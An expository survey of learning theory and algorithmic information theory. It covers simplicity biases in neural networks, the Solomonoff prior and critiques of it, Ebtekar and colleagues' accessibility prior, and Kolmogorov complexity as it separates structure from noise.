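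Standard results in singular learning theory assume that examples are independent draws from one source. In these results, V is the size of the region of weights whose average loss on that source is within ε of the best possible, and log2(1/V) grows as λ log2(1/ε) when ε is small. The learning coefficient λ is low when many weights can change without affecting the loss. Bushnaq's bound doesn't need independence, so it would still hold for a classifier that first sees animals outdoors and later sees them indoors. But it requires the networks in the region to agree with w\* on all inputs, not just on average. This stricter condition makes the region smaller and log2(1/V) larger.

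The bound resembles Solomonoff's but would match it only if log2(1/V) were about as small as the length of the shortest program for the same function. Bushnaq thinks that a mixture of programs can predict nearly as well as a mixture of networks, since a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The converse is probably false in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials. It might hold for architectures that can imitate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he hasn't been able to prove it, because the weights a program doesn't use must be harmless whatever their values. In his attempts, log2(1/V) came out as the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1.

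### What gradient descent finds

Training follows one path through the possible weights from a random starting point, rather than averaging over all of them. The weights that produce a function could therefore fill a large volume and still be hard to reach.

For their seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues tested whether random sampling predicts the results of gradient descent. They estimated the probability of ending up at complexity K as proportional to

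P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that random weights have complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits all the examples. With an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, it is about 0.1%. The formula captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, over 1,000 random starting points and training sets, for targets of different complexity. In this system, then, gradient descent mostly found what random sampling would lead us to expect.

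Other experiments also suggest that gradient descent isn't essential for generalization. Ebtekar and colleagues point to studies in which networks found by random search generalized well. Mingard and colleagues limit their conclusion to why large networks generalize at all. They think gradient descent adds useful biases of its own, which may help explain why some networks outperform others.

Weight decay may link gradient descent to short programs. Musat cites experiments on grokking, in which networks first memorized their training data and only much later began to do well on new data, without any new training examples. We would expect this if weight decay kept moving the network towards smaller weights, and so towards shorter programs, after it had fitted the data. But Musat's theorem covers only the smallest possible weights, and it doesn't show that training reaches them.

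Shaw and colleagues found a case where training failed to reach the minimum of their own objective. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A short program can do this by flipping a single bit of memory at every one. They built a practical version of their objective, in which a weight costs few bits if it is close to one of a few common values, and the network saves further bits on weights that don't need to be precise. They then trained transformers from random weights and from weights that they had built by hand with their compiler, and tested them on data unlike the training examples:

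| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly favoured the hand-built solution, which was over 3,000 times shorter and the only one that generalized well, but gradient descent didn't find it. In a simpler network with the same problem, the common values had collapsed into a single cluster, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. A better optimizer might avoid this, but the experiment shows that gradient descent can miss a short program even when the training objective rewards finding one.

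Goldblum and colleagues offer more favourable evidence, from data unlike the kind their networks were designed for. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small image networks to predict the labels. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the pixels in these images had no meaningful arrangement. The error bounds, computed with Lotfi and colleagues' compression method, still came close to the test error. A preference for short descriptions can therefore account for most of the networks' success on these tables.

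However, this method restricts training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable numbers. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find short, accurate descriptions under that restriction, but does not show whether gradient descent would find them without it.

They also tested GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, on number sequences from short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula using only addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with this complexity, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a huge amount of text, in which simple sequences are presumably common, so this result may reflect that text as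 much as any tendency of gradient descent.

### Networks trained on random programs

If training data can create a preference for short programs, one could choose the data to create one. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the output. They wanted a network that could recognize the pattern in a new sequence without changing its weights.

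The method works because, when sequences come from randomly chosen sources, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each one is chosen. When the sources are random programs, that mixture is a version of Solomonoff's. The programs must have limits on their length and running time, but researchers can raise these limits as they train larger networks on more data. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. Ebtekar and colleagues count this among the preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, although critics such as Sterkenburg dispute that it is the right ideal.

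A real network only approximates the best predictor. Li and Teng showed in October 2026 that an approximation can be good on average and still make large errors on rare sources. They compare this to training a small model to imitate a large one, where the small model may do nearly as well overall but much worse on rare kinds of input.

They also give a bound for whole families of tasks. Suppose the network's average loss is η bits above the minimum, and a family makes up a fraction W of the training data. The network's average error on the family then exceeds that of a mixture designed for it by at most order

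log2(1/W) + η/W.

If η is 0.01 bits and the family makes up one-millionth of the data, the second term is 10,000. If engineers add enough examples to raise the share to 10%, and training still comes within 0.01 bits of the minimum, the second term drops to 0.1 and the first drops from 20 to 3.3. This is an argument for mixing data from random programs with real data on the tasks that matter. The same bound applies when engineers adapt a trained network to a new task while continuing to show it some of the old data. Increasing the new task's share improves the guarantee for that task but weakens it for the old ones.

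With a limited sample, a network may also assign probability zero to something that never occurred in training but occurs later, which makes its log loss infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the approximation with squared error, which is bounded. The part of the expected error caused by limited training data then shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. Suppose a network trains on programs for one machine and is tested on tasks from another, and complexities under the two machines differ by at most c bits. For an exact mixture, the extra error is at most of order c. For an approximate mixture, Li and Teng's bound adds a term of order 4^c η. Even at c = 10, 4^c is about a million, so the bound is of little use unless η is extremely small.

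## Is the Solomonoff prior the right ideal?

Even if neural networks favour functions with short programs, that doesn't explain why short programs should predict well. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for induction that practical methods should try to approach. Critics reply that no usable method can keep the prior's main advantage, and that the choice of universal machine determines which functions have short programs.

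### Why learning needs a bias

No Free Lunch theorems state that no learning method is better than all others unless we assume something about the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Any fixed rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

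In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar results for classifiers, counting only errors on inputs outside the training sample. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform average already assumes a world in which the past tells us nothing about the future. They defend the weaker claim, which needs no average, that any rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some predictions over others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to scientists' trust in testing on held-out data, which must also correspond to some assumption about which problems are likely.

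Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same 19 numbers. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one in 19 of them gives each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19,

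fits equally well and gives 9.

Both functions belong to small classes, which are less likely to fit the data by luck. The first is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. So class size gives us no reason to prefer the first. Choosing the second class feels like cheating, but the usual measures of overfitting give both classes the same value. They depend on how flexible a class is, and adding x³ − 4x² to every function doesn't change that.

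Past experience can't supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each with its own fixed function, that survive a day only if they answer that day's input x with x. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will answer a new input correctly on the fourth day, the same share as on the first. Selection only helps if the population started with a useful bias. The same counting applies to learning a bias from a series of earlier problems.

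### The case for the prior

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are far from uniformly random. They used trained networks to compress the labels of many image and tabular datasets well below the size of a plain list, which is almost never possible with random labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if problems are drawn from the Solomonoff prior, there is a free lunch, though possibly a small one.

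Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the evidence, but they point out that it is itself past experience. They ask why the next dataset should resemble the earlier ones, and in which language we should measure its complexity.

The regret bound avoids the first question because it limits the mixture's extra loss relative to any computable predictor, whatever the data. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that although we can't prove induction will succeed, perhaps we can prove that it succeeds whenever any method does.

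### Putnam's diagonal argument

The mixture is not computable, so we cannot use it. In 1963, Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method can learn every computable sequence.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence that p never learns. We choose the sequence one bit at a time, writing a 1 if p gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. Each bit then had a probability of at most 1/2 under p, so p's log loss is at least one bit per step. But since p is computable, so is the sequence, and a predictor that runs the same procedure has zero loss. After a million steps, p's total loss is at least a million bits higher than that predictor's.

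The procedure produces the sequence 010101... for Laplace's rule of succession. The rule's probability that the next bit is 1 is exactly 1/2 before each 0 and less than 1/2 before each 1. We could mix Laplace's rule with a predictor for alternating bits, but the mixture would also be computable, so it would have its own diagonal sequence.

Levin's framework enlarges the set of predictors to the semicomputable semimeasures, which include the mixture M. But Sterkenburg points out that this doesn't make M's predictions semicomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but not the predictions, which are ratios of two such values.

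To prove this, suppose a program could approximate the predicted probability of a 1 from below. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until the program's estimate for the next 1 exceeds 1/2, writing a 0, and repeating these two steps forever. The estimate must exceed 1/2 eventually, because otherwise the sequence would continue with ones forever, and M learns every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is computable, yet before each of its infinitely many zeros, M predicts a 1 with probability above 1/2. So M never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction.

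A program can still produce estimates that converge to M's predictions, but the estimates may move away from the right value before they settle. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop refining the estimate at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat the prior as an idealization, the limit of unlimited computing time. They note that one approximation, which divides its time among all programs according to their length, predicts nearly as well as any predictor that is both short and fast. But its running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor it has to match. Matching a 20-bit program would take about a million times as long as running it, and matching a 1,000-bit program would be infeasible.

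### The choice of machine

There are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" machines, on which a run of endless zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones, with "gruesome" machines, on which the reverse is true. "Gruesome" alludes to Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if observed so far and blue otherwise. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. A language with a short word for "grue" makes blue the simple prediction.

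A gruesome machine is easy to construct. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing a universal prior with any semicomputable predictor gives another universal prior. Let ρ be the predictor that expects ten zeros followed by endless ones, and define

M′(x) = 0.999 ρ(x) + 0.001 M(x).

Two universal machines can have Solomonoff priors, M and M′, that differ sharply on a particular prediction. After ten zeros, M′ assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the next bit being 1. On any sequence, its log loss exceeds that of M by at most log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. An invariance constant of 10 bits is therefore enough to reverse a confident prediction. By choosing the machine, we can give the strings of any fixed length almost any weights.

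The usual reply is that such differences disappear as data accumulate. If the eleventh bit is a 0, it rules out ρ, and M′ agrees with M from then on. More generally, Neth uses a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to show that any two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled into proper probabilities, eventually agree about the whole future, with probability 1 under each prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

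But the theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. We could build the same trap with ones that start after a million zeros. Sterkenburg also notes that any two of these priors have exceptional sequences on which their predictions never converge. Leike and Hutter give a related limit for deterministic sequences. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions.

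If there were a natural machine, we could use only that one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with moves more likely when the interpreter is short, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then we have to choose the reference machine.

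If a system acts as well as predicts, a bad choice of universal machine can keep it from ever correcting a false belief. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives a large weight to an environment in which any departure from a fixed policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent expects more than a tiny reward from following the policy, it never departs from it, so it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. A system that only predicts still gets such evidence, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

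### What approximations lose

Neth argues that the replies to these objections conflict. Supporters answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all Solomonoff priors eventually agree, and the objection about computability by saying that we can use approximations. But computable approximations need not agree with each other, even in the long run.

For example, one predictor might treat every bit as a fair coin flip, while another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to endless zeros. If the data are all zeros, the second predictor soon gives a probability close to 1 that the next 1,000 bits will be zeros. The first always gives this a probability of 2^-1,000, so the gap between their predictions grows with more data.

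The reason is that only the first predictor gives the infinite sequence of zeros a probability of zero. Putnam's argument implies that every computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different approximations can exclude different sequences. We could accept only approximations that exclude the same ones, but then we would be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

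Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate the prior gives almost no guidance. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine that runs only this method within some time limit, so the method counts as an approximation of that machine's Solomonoff prior. We would need a reason to prefer one approximation to another, and none of them is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence.

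He also doubts that simplicity explains why the prior works. The proofs use dominance, which requires only that every predictor in the list has a positive weight. The same set of priors results if the machines read flips of a biased coin instead of a fair one, even though a program's length then no longer determines its weight. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten ones has a weight of about 0.35, and a program of ten zeros has a weight of one in ten billion.

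The bound on the mixture's regret against a predictor depends on that predictor's weight, so which predictors get large weights matters a great deal when the data is finite. But this doesn't show that simplicity is the right basis for choosing them, because any set of weights corresponds to the codeword lengths of some code, and whatever the prior favours is simple in that code.

Sterkenburg therefore wants researchers to identify each learning method's particular bias and ask which data that bias suits. He sees Mingard and colleagues' experiment on random networks as a starting point for this work, but thinks that calling the bias an approximation to a universal prior adds little.

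Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar proposal for the No Free Lunch theorems. Many standard algorithms need a model class as well as data, and the user chooses the class. Learning theory can show that picking the hypothesis with the lowest training error works well relative to the best hypothesis in a suitable class, and that picking the one with the highest error does not. This works for an engineer with one well-understood task, but it is less satisfying for general-purpose AI models, whose users bring tasks that nobody anticipated. Ebtekar and colleagues are trying to explain how such models generalize.

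### A prior that includes what the learner already has

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues answered the machine objection by replacing simplicity with accessibility, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Information is accessible if a short string is enough to retrieve it. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, one could write out the whole play, send a compressed file, or give a download command to a computer with internet access. If the recipient already owns a copy, the words "text of Hamlet" are enough.

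A learner's information vantage point is everything it can already consult. A universal machine gets an extra read-only tape, q, that holds this information. Let M_q(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x when it can read q and its program consists of coin flips. A short program can then find and use any software or dataset in q. If the learner prefers another programming language, q can contain an interpreter for it.

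Their regret theorem measures how much a rival predictor p knows about the data x beyond what is in q. Define the algorithmic mutual information as

I_q(p : x) = log2 ( M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x) ),

where M_{p,q} can read the rival's code as well as q. This is the number of bits of log loss that access to the code would save. The theorem says that for every sequence x,

loss of M_q − loss of p ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant.

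The proof again uses dominance. A fixed short program can run any predictor written on the tape, so the loss of M_{p,q} exceeds that of p by at most a constant number of bits. The loss of M_q exceeds that of M_{p,q} by exactly I_q(p : x), and adding the two differences gives the theorem.

This improves on the older bound, which grows with the full length of the rival's code. Suppose the rival's code includes a gigabyte of random numbers unrelated to the data. Under the older bound, its lead could be as large as 8 billion bits. Under the new one, its lead can only be small, because the random numbers don't help predict x. But if the code contains 1,000 bits of next year's sports results, the rival could be about 1,000 bits ahead.

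A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If someone writes r bits of new code that generates a predictor, possibly using q and random numbers, the predictor's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant. An engineer can therefore beat M_q by a large margin only if she has information that isn't in q or happens to write a lot of code that fits the data.

On the 19-point problem, we can easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first observation. To settle on x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) that early, a program would need to contain information equivalent to the observations still to come. Naming three of the 19 points takes about 10 bits, so this function would start with roughly a thousandth of the weight of f(x) = x. This difference in what is accessible to us breaks the tie between the two classes of 361 functions, without any claim that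 the world favors straight lines.

### What the reply leaves open

The theorem shows that no accessible predictor would have done much better than M_q, but M_q's predictions may still be inaccurate. If a computable source generates the data, the average loss of M_q exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the complexity of that source given q, plus a constant. But the source may be very complex given q, and nothing in q rules that out.

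q is still defined relative to a machine, and the constant depends on which one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a basic machine that is easy to build from the laws of physics, chosen to keep the constants small. That seems reasonable, and a few dozen bits hardly matter over a million observations, but they can matter a lot over three. A machine that described the second function in 20 fewer bits would reverse the preference on the 19-point problem.

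It also matters whether we put past data into q or treat them as the start of the sequence. Suppose the past data are a long run of zeros. A predictor that has predicted the whole sequence gives the next symbol a probability of being 1 that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A predictor that starts afresh, with the zeros only as input, always gives a 1 at least some fixed probability, because it has to do well against rivals judged only on the new data, including one that always predicts 1. Restarting limits the regret on each new task separately, but the limit on total regret grows with the number of tasks. Which version is ideal depends on what we want to minimize.

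M_q is no more computable than M, so Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma still apply to anything we can run. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and accuracy to other work. We can use their theorem to learn how much room for improvement there might be, but not to choose between two computationally feasible methods.

### What the dispute means for generalization bounds

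Generalization bounds need much less from the prior. The countable-hypothesis bound holds for any universal machine, however unnatural, as long as we fix the machine before seeing the sample. A bad choice only makes descriptions longer and the bound looser.

How much the bound loosens depends on the length of the description and the number of examples. The table shows the Hoeffding penalty at 95% confidence for two models from earlier sections, and how it grows if a less suitable machine adds 1,000 or 100,000 bits to the description.

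| Model | Examples | Original penalty | 1,000 extra bits | 100,000 extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-bit adaptation of a language-model judge | 792 | 0.19 | 0.69 | above 1 |
| 5,000-byte model | 60,000 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 5,000-byte model | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The judge's 80-bit description is a practical use of an information vantage point, since its decoder already contains the original model.

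In the regret theorem, q can contain anything, even the data the learner is about to predict. But q cannot contain the labelled training sample in a generalization bound, because the prior would then depend on the sample.

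## Why can noise and structure have the same Kolmogorov complexity?

Kolmogorov complexity is the total number of bits in the shortest program that outputs a string. Some of those bits may encode a rule that covers many cases, while others record details that follow no rule, and the total doesn't show how many are of each kind. A highly structured string can therefore have the same complexity as one that is mostly noise.

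### Six strings of a million bits

The table gives rough complexities for six strings, each a million bits long. The figures leave out the constant that depends on the machine and are based on the assumption that English prose can be compressed to 2 bits per character at best.

| String | Approximate K, in bits |
|---|---|
| All zeros | under 100 |
| Binary digits of π | perhaps 1,000 |
| 125,000 characters of prose, at 8 bits each | 250,000 |
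| 250,000 coin flips, then 750,000 zeros | 250,000 |
| A novel of 500,000 characters, perfectly compressed | 1,000,000 |
| Fair coin flips | 1,000,000 |

A program that prints a string of zeros only needs to contain the string's length. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that the string has the same Kolmogorov complexity as the number giving its length, up to a constant. A patternless number can take about 20 more bits to describe than a round number of similar size, such as a million.

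An ordinary compression program wouldn't shorten the digits of π, although a short program can compute them. (The output of a pseudorandom generator is similar.)

K does not measure how much there is to learn from a string. A sequence of random coin flips typically has nearly the highest K possible for its length, but there is nothing to learn from it that would help predict other flips. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an animal with its pixels shuffled. The shuffled version is harder to compress than the original, yet a model can learn almost nothing from it. The same is true of files of randomly generated passwords and keys.

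The two strings with a complexity of 250,000 bits show the problem most clearly. One contains spelling, grammar and a story. The other is an incompressible string with zeros appended, a method Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) use in *Algorithmic statistics* to get a string of intermediate complexity. By choosing how many zeros to append, we can match the complexity of any text.

The compressed novel is as complex as the coin flips because a shortest program can't itself be compressed much. If a much shorter program could print the novel's shortest program, we could add a fixed instruction to run the result and get a program for the novel that is shorter than the shortest one. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, compares this to communication, where the most informative messages have the least redundancy and so look like noise.

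### Memorized noise and learned rules

The penalty in the countable-hypothesis bound depends on the network's complexity, not the data's. A sample can therefore contain any amount of noise without raising the penalty, as long as the network doesn't reproduce that noise.

Suppose a sample has 60,000 examples in two equally common classes, and careless labelling has flipped each label with probability 17.4%. The correct rule takes 100 bits. A network that follows this rule gets about 17.4% of the training labels wrong, but its penalty is only 0.03. Another network follows the same rule and also memorizes the flipped labels, so it has no training errors. Recording which 10,440 of the 60,000 labels are wrong takes about 40,000 bits, which raises the penalty to 0.48.

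Suppose a different sample of the same size has correct labels and a more complicated subject. A network needs 40,000 bits of real rules to get all these labels right, and its penalty is also 0.48.

| Network | Description, in bits | Training error | Bound on new errors | Actual error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, noisy labels | 100 | 17.4% | 20% | 17.4% |
| Simple rule plus memorized labels | 40,100 | 0% | 48% | at least 17.4% |
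| Complicated rules, correct labels | 40,000 | 0% | 48% | possibly near 0% |

The last two networks have practically the same description length, the same training error and the same guarantee. Only their errors on new data differ, because nobody can predict random flips. We would need fresh examples to detect this difference.

The bound is more informative when we compare networks on the same sample. On the noisy sample, dropping the memorized labels lowers the bound from 48% to 20%. On the other sample, dropping the 40,000 bits of rules would leave a network that guesses, with a bound above 50%. So comparing bounds can show that a network would have a lower bound without some of its bits, but only if we already have a simpler network to compare it with.

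An experiment that Wilson describes has a similar limitation. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, fitted the CIFAR-10 training photographs without error, even after researchers had altered many of the labels. As they altered more labels, its accuracy on new pictures fell steadily, and so did its marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the model's prior. Noisier labels therefore needed a longer code. The researchers knew that the extra bits came from noise because they had added it themselves. With an ordinary dataset, a long code could equally well mean that the subject is difficult.

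### Noise that training adds

A network can also contain random information that was not in the data. *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990) contrasts neural networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training examples. The training data and the program are enough to rebuild that classifier exactly, so its complexity is at most that of the two together. A neural network starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different functions from the same data.

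Let d be the training data and b the training program. Their bound on the average complexity of the learned function is, up to a constant,

average K(h) ≤ K(d) + K(b) + H,

where H is the entropy of the distribution over functions that training on d could produce. If training leads to one of 1,024 equally likely functions, H is 10 bits.

Exceptions to a rule can take far more bits to describe than the rule itself. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld imagine a learner that ends up with the parity rule for 32-bit inputs plus 10,000 arbitrary exceptions. The rule takes a few words to state, but specifying which 10,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs are exceptions takes about 200,000 bits.

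They identify two ways such arbitrary choices arise. If a network can't fit all its training examples, which ones it misses may depend on chance. If many functions fit the examples equally well, how the network treats other inputs may also depend on chance.

However, this kind of noise can add very little to K. If the starting weights come from a random seed of, say, 64 bits, K(h) exceeds the complexity of the data and program by at most about 64 bits, even though the exceptions are just as arbitrary as before.

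Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's remedy is to train many copies of the network from different random weights and average their outputs. An average over infinitely many copies is less complex than all the copies together because it no longer depends on any particular random choice. The data, the training program and a short instruction to replicate and average are enough to specify it.

They tested this on points in a plane. The correct label depended only on which side of a vertical line a point lay, but they flipped each label with a probability of 10% and then moved each point slightly at random. They trained 20 networks with 20 hidden units each on the same 200 points, and lost three of them to a disk failure. The remaining 17 did as follows on the training points and on 1,000 new ones:

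| Classifier | Training errors, of 200 | Test errors, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, mean of 17 | 6.1 | 223 |
| Average of the 17 networks' outputs | 4 | 200 |
| One network without hidden units | 31 | 169 |
| The correct rule | not given | 170 |

The averaged classifier made fewer test errors than any single network, whose totals ranged from 205 to 254. It still made 30 more errors than the correct rule, while a typical single network made 53 more. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the flipped labels, because all 17 networks learned from the same ones and averaging can remove only what differs between networks. The network without hidden units could only have a straight boundary, which couldn't bend around mislabelled points.

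This is one small experiment, and it measured errors rather than complexity. The theoretical argument also applies only to an average over infinitely many networks. An exact description of 17 averaged networks may need all 17 sets of random weights, and could be longer than the description of a single network.

The result does count against judging a learner by how many functions it can represent. Averages of networks can represent more functions than single networks, so by that standard they should generalize worse.

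### Why nobody can certify noise

A short program for a string proves that the string has structure. But Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that no fixed system of axioms can prove that a string lacks structure if the string's complexity is above a certain limit.

The proof is similar to the proof that no program can compute K, but it uses a list of theorems instead of the K-calculator. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, so a computer can list all its theorems. Suppose the axioms and rules fit into 4,000 bits. We add a routine that goes through the theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > 5,000", for any string x, and then prints x. If the routine takes 900 bits and the number 5,000 takes about 25, the whole program has about 4,925 bits.

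If the search found a proof that some string x has no program of 5,000 bits or fewer, this program would print x. But the program is only 4,925 bits long, so the theorem would be false. If the system proves only true statements, the search never ends, and the system proves no theorem of this form.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) gives a version that assumes only consistency, for systems with basic arithmetic. If x had a short program, the system could prove this by tracing the program's run step by step, which would contradict its own theorem that x has none.

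Shen's *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) puts the limit for the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory at no more than roughly 100,000 bits on most natural machines. Finzi and colleagues say it is often at most a few thousand. Shen points out that because of this limit, if we toss a coin a million times, we can't prove that the resulting string's complexity is above 100,000 bits, even though it almost certainly is. The chance that it isn't is below 2^-900,000.

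We can prove more if we add axioms, but the axioms must contain about as much information as the theorems we want. Chaitin shows that proving a particular n-bit string random takes about n bits of axioms. About n bits are also enough, if they state how many programs of up to n bits eventually halt. We could then run all these programs in parallel until that many had halted, and the others would never halt. The outputs would give us the complexity of every string whose complexity is at most n bits, and every other string must be more complex. But no algorithm can calculate the number of halting programs for every n, and the proofs would be enormously long.

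Chaitin also took the theorem to show that the information in a set of axioms measures their power. Raatikainen (1998), in *On interpreting Chaitin's incompleteness theorem*, rejects the standard view that the limit reflects a theory's strength, and argues that the limit depends on how one encodes the Turing machines. This dispute doesn't affect the problem of certifying noise, because there is a limit for every choice of machine.

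The theorem also allows for good evidence that a string is incompressible. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a million times can be almost certain that the result is incompressible, because she knows how it was produced. That evidence is missing if the same string is found in a file. If every compression program fails on it, the string may be noise, or it may have a short program, as the digits of π do, but one that nobody has thought of.

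The same uncertainty applies to networks. Suppose the shortest description we can find for a network takes 40,000 bits. If the limit for our axioms is below 10,000 bits, we generally can't prove that the network has no 10,000-bit description, so we can't prove that most of the 40,000 bits are memorized accidents.

### What a second quantity should measure

Even if we could calculate K exactly, it wouldn't distinguish the prose from the coin flips followed by zeros, because both have a complexity of 250,000 bits. To tell them apart, we need a second quantity that depends on what a good model of each string looks like.

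Vereshchagin and Shen require two things of a model P, which is a probability distribution over strings. It should be simple, so K(P) should be small. The string x should also be a plausible result of drawing from P. They measure how implausible it is by the randomness deficiency,

d(x|P) = −log2 P(x) − K(x|P).

The randomness deficiency of x under a model P is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x, given P, is shorter than the code P provides for x. If x is drawn from P, the chance of a deficiency above c bits is at most 2^-c.

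A fair coin is a simple model, but we should reject it for a string of a million zeros, because the string's deficiency under that model is almost a million bits. For a million actual coin flips, the deficiency is close to zero. Low deficiency alone isn't enough either, since a model that allows only the string x always has a deficiency near zero but is as complex as x.

For the string of 250,000 flips and 750,000 zeros, the model "any 250,000 bits, then zeros" takes under 100 bits to state and has almost no deficiency. A fair-coin model of the prose has a deficiency of about 750,000 bits. A model of the prose with almost no deficiency would have to include all the regularities that a program can exploit, which might take tens of thousands of bits. Sophistication, the complexity of the simplest adequate model, could then distinguish two strings with the same K.

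If a novel is perfectly compressed into a million bits, the resulting file is a typical string of that length, as a million coin flips would be. "Any million bits" is an adequate model for both, so the model doesn't distinguish them. The novel's language and story reappear only when someone runs the file as a program.

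## Can a shortest description be split into structure and noise?

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to divide the information in a single string x into a regular part and a random part. The first part describes a finite set of strings that contains x, and the second specifies which member of the set x is. The first part holds the regularities, and the second holds the noise. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a series of astronomical observations, where the first part could contain the laws of gravity and the second the measurement errors.

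Kolmogorov published only a few lines about this idea. Vereshchagin and Vitányi worked out much of the theory almost thirty years later, and had to rely partly on the memories of people who had heard him speak. One of them, the information theorist Thomas Cover, recalled spending many hours trying to understand the motivation.

### A set and a position in it

For a finite set S, let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that prints a list of all its members and then halts. If S has |S| members and x is one of them, we can state the position of x in the list with log2 |S| bits. The program and the position together describe x, so

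K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S| + c.

If we flip a coin that lands heads one time in ten a million times and get exactly 100,000 heads, written as ones, a natural choice for S is the set of all million-bit strings with 100,000 ones. Describing S takes 20 bits for the length and 17 for the number of ones, plus a few bits to mark where those numbers end and a constant for the instructions. S has about 2^468,986 members, so the string's position in S takes about 469,000 bits, almost exactly the entropy of the flips.

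The program has to halt after printing the set's members. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that, without this requirement, a program could print the members one by one and never indicate that the list was complete. The set of all strings with complexity at most k would then have a very short description: run all programs of up to k bits and print whatever they output. This set has roughly 2^k members, so every string of complexity k would have a nearly perfect two-part code with almost nothing in the first part. A program that prints the same list and halts needs about k bits, because it must contain enough information to determine when the last string has been printed.

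### Typical members

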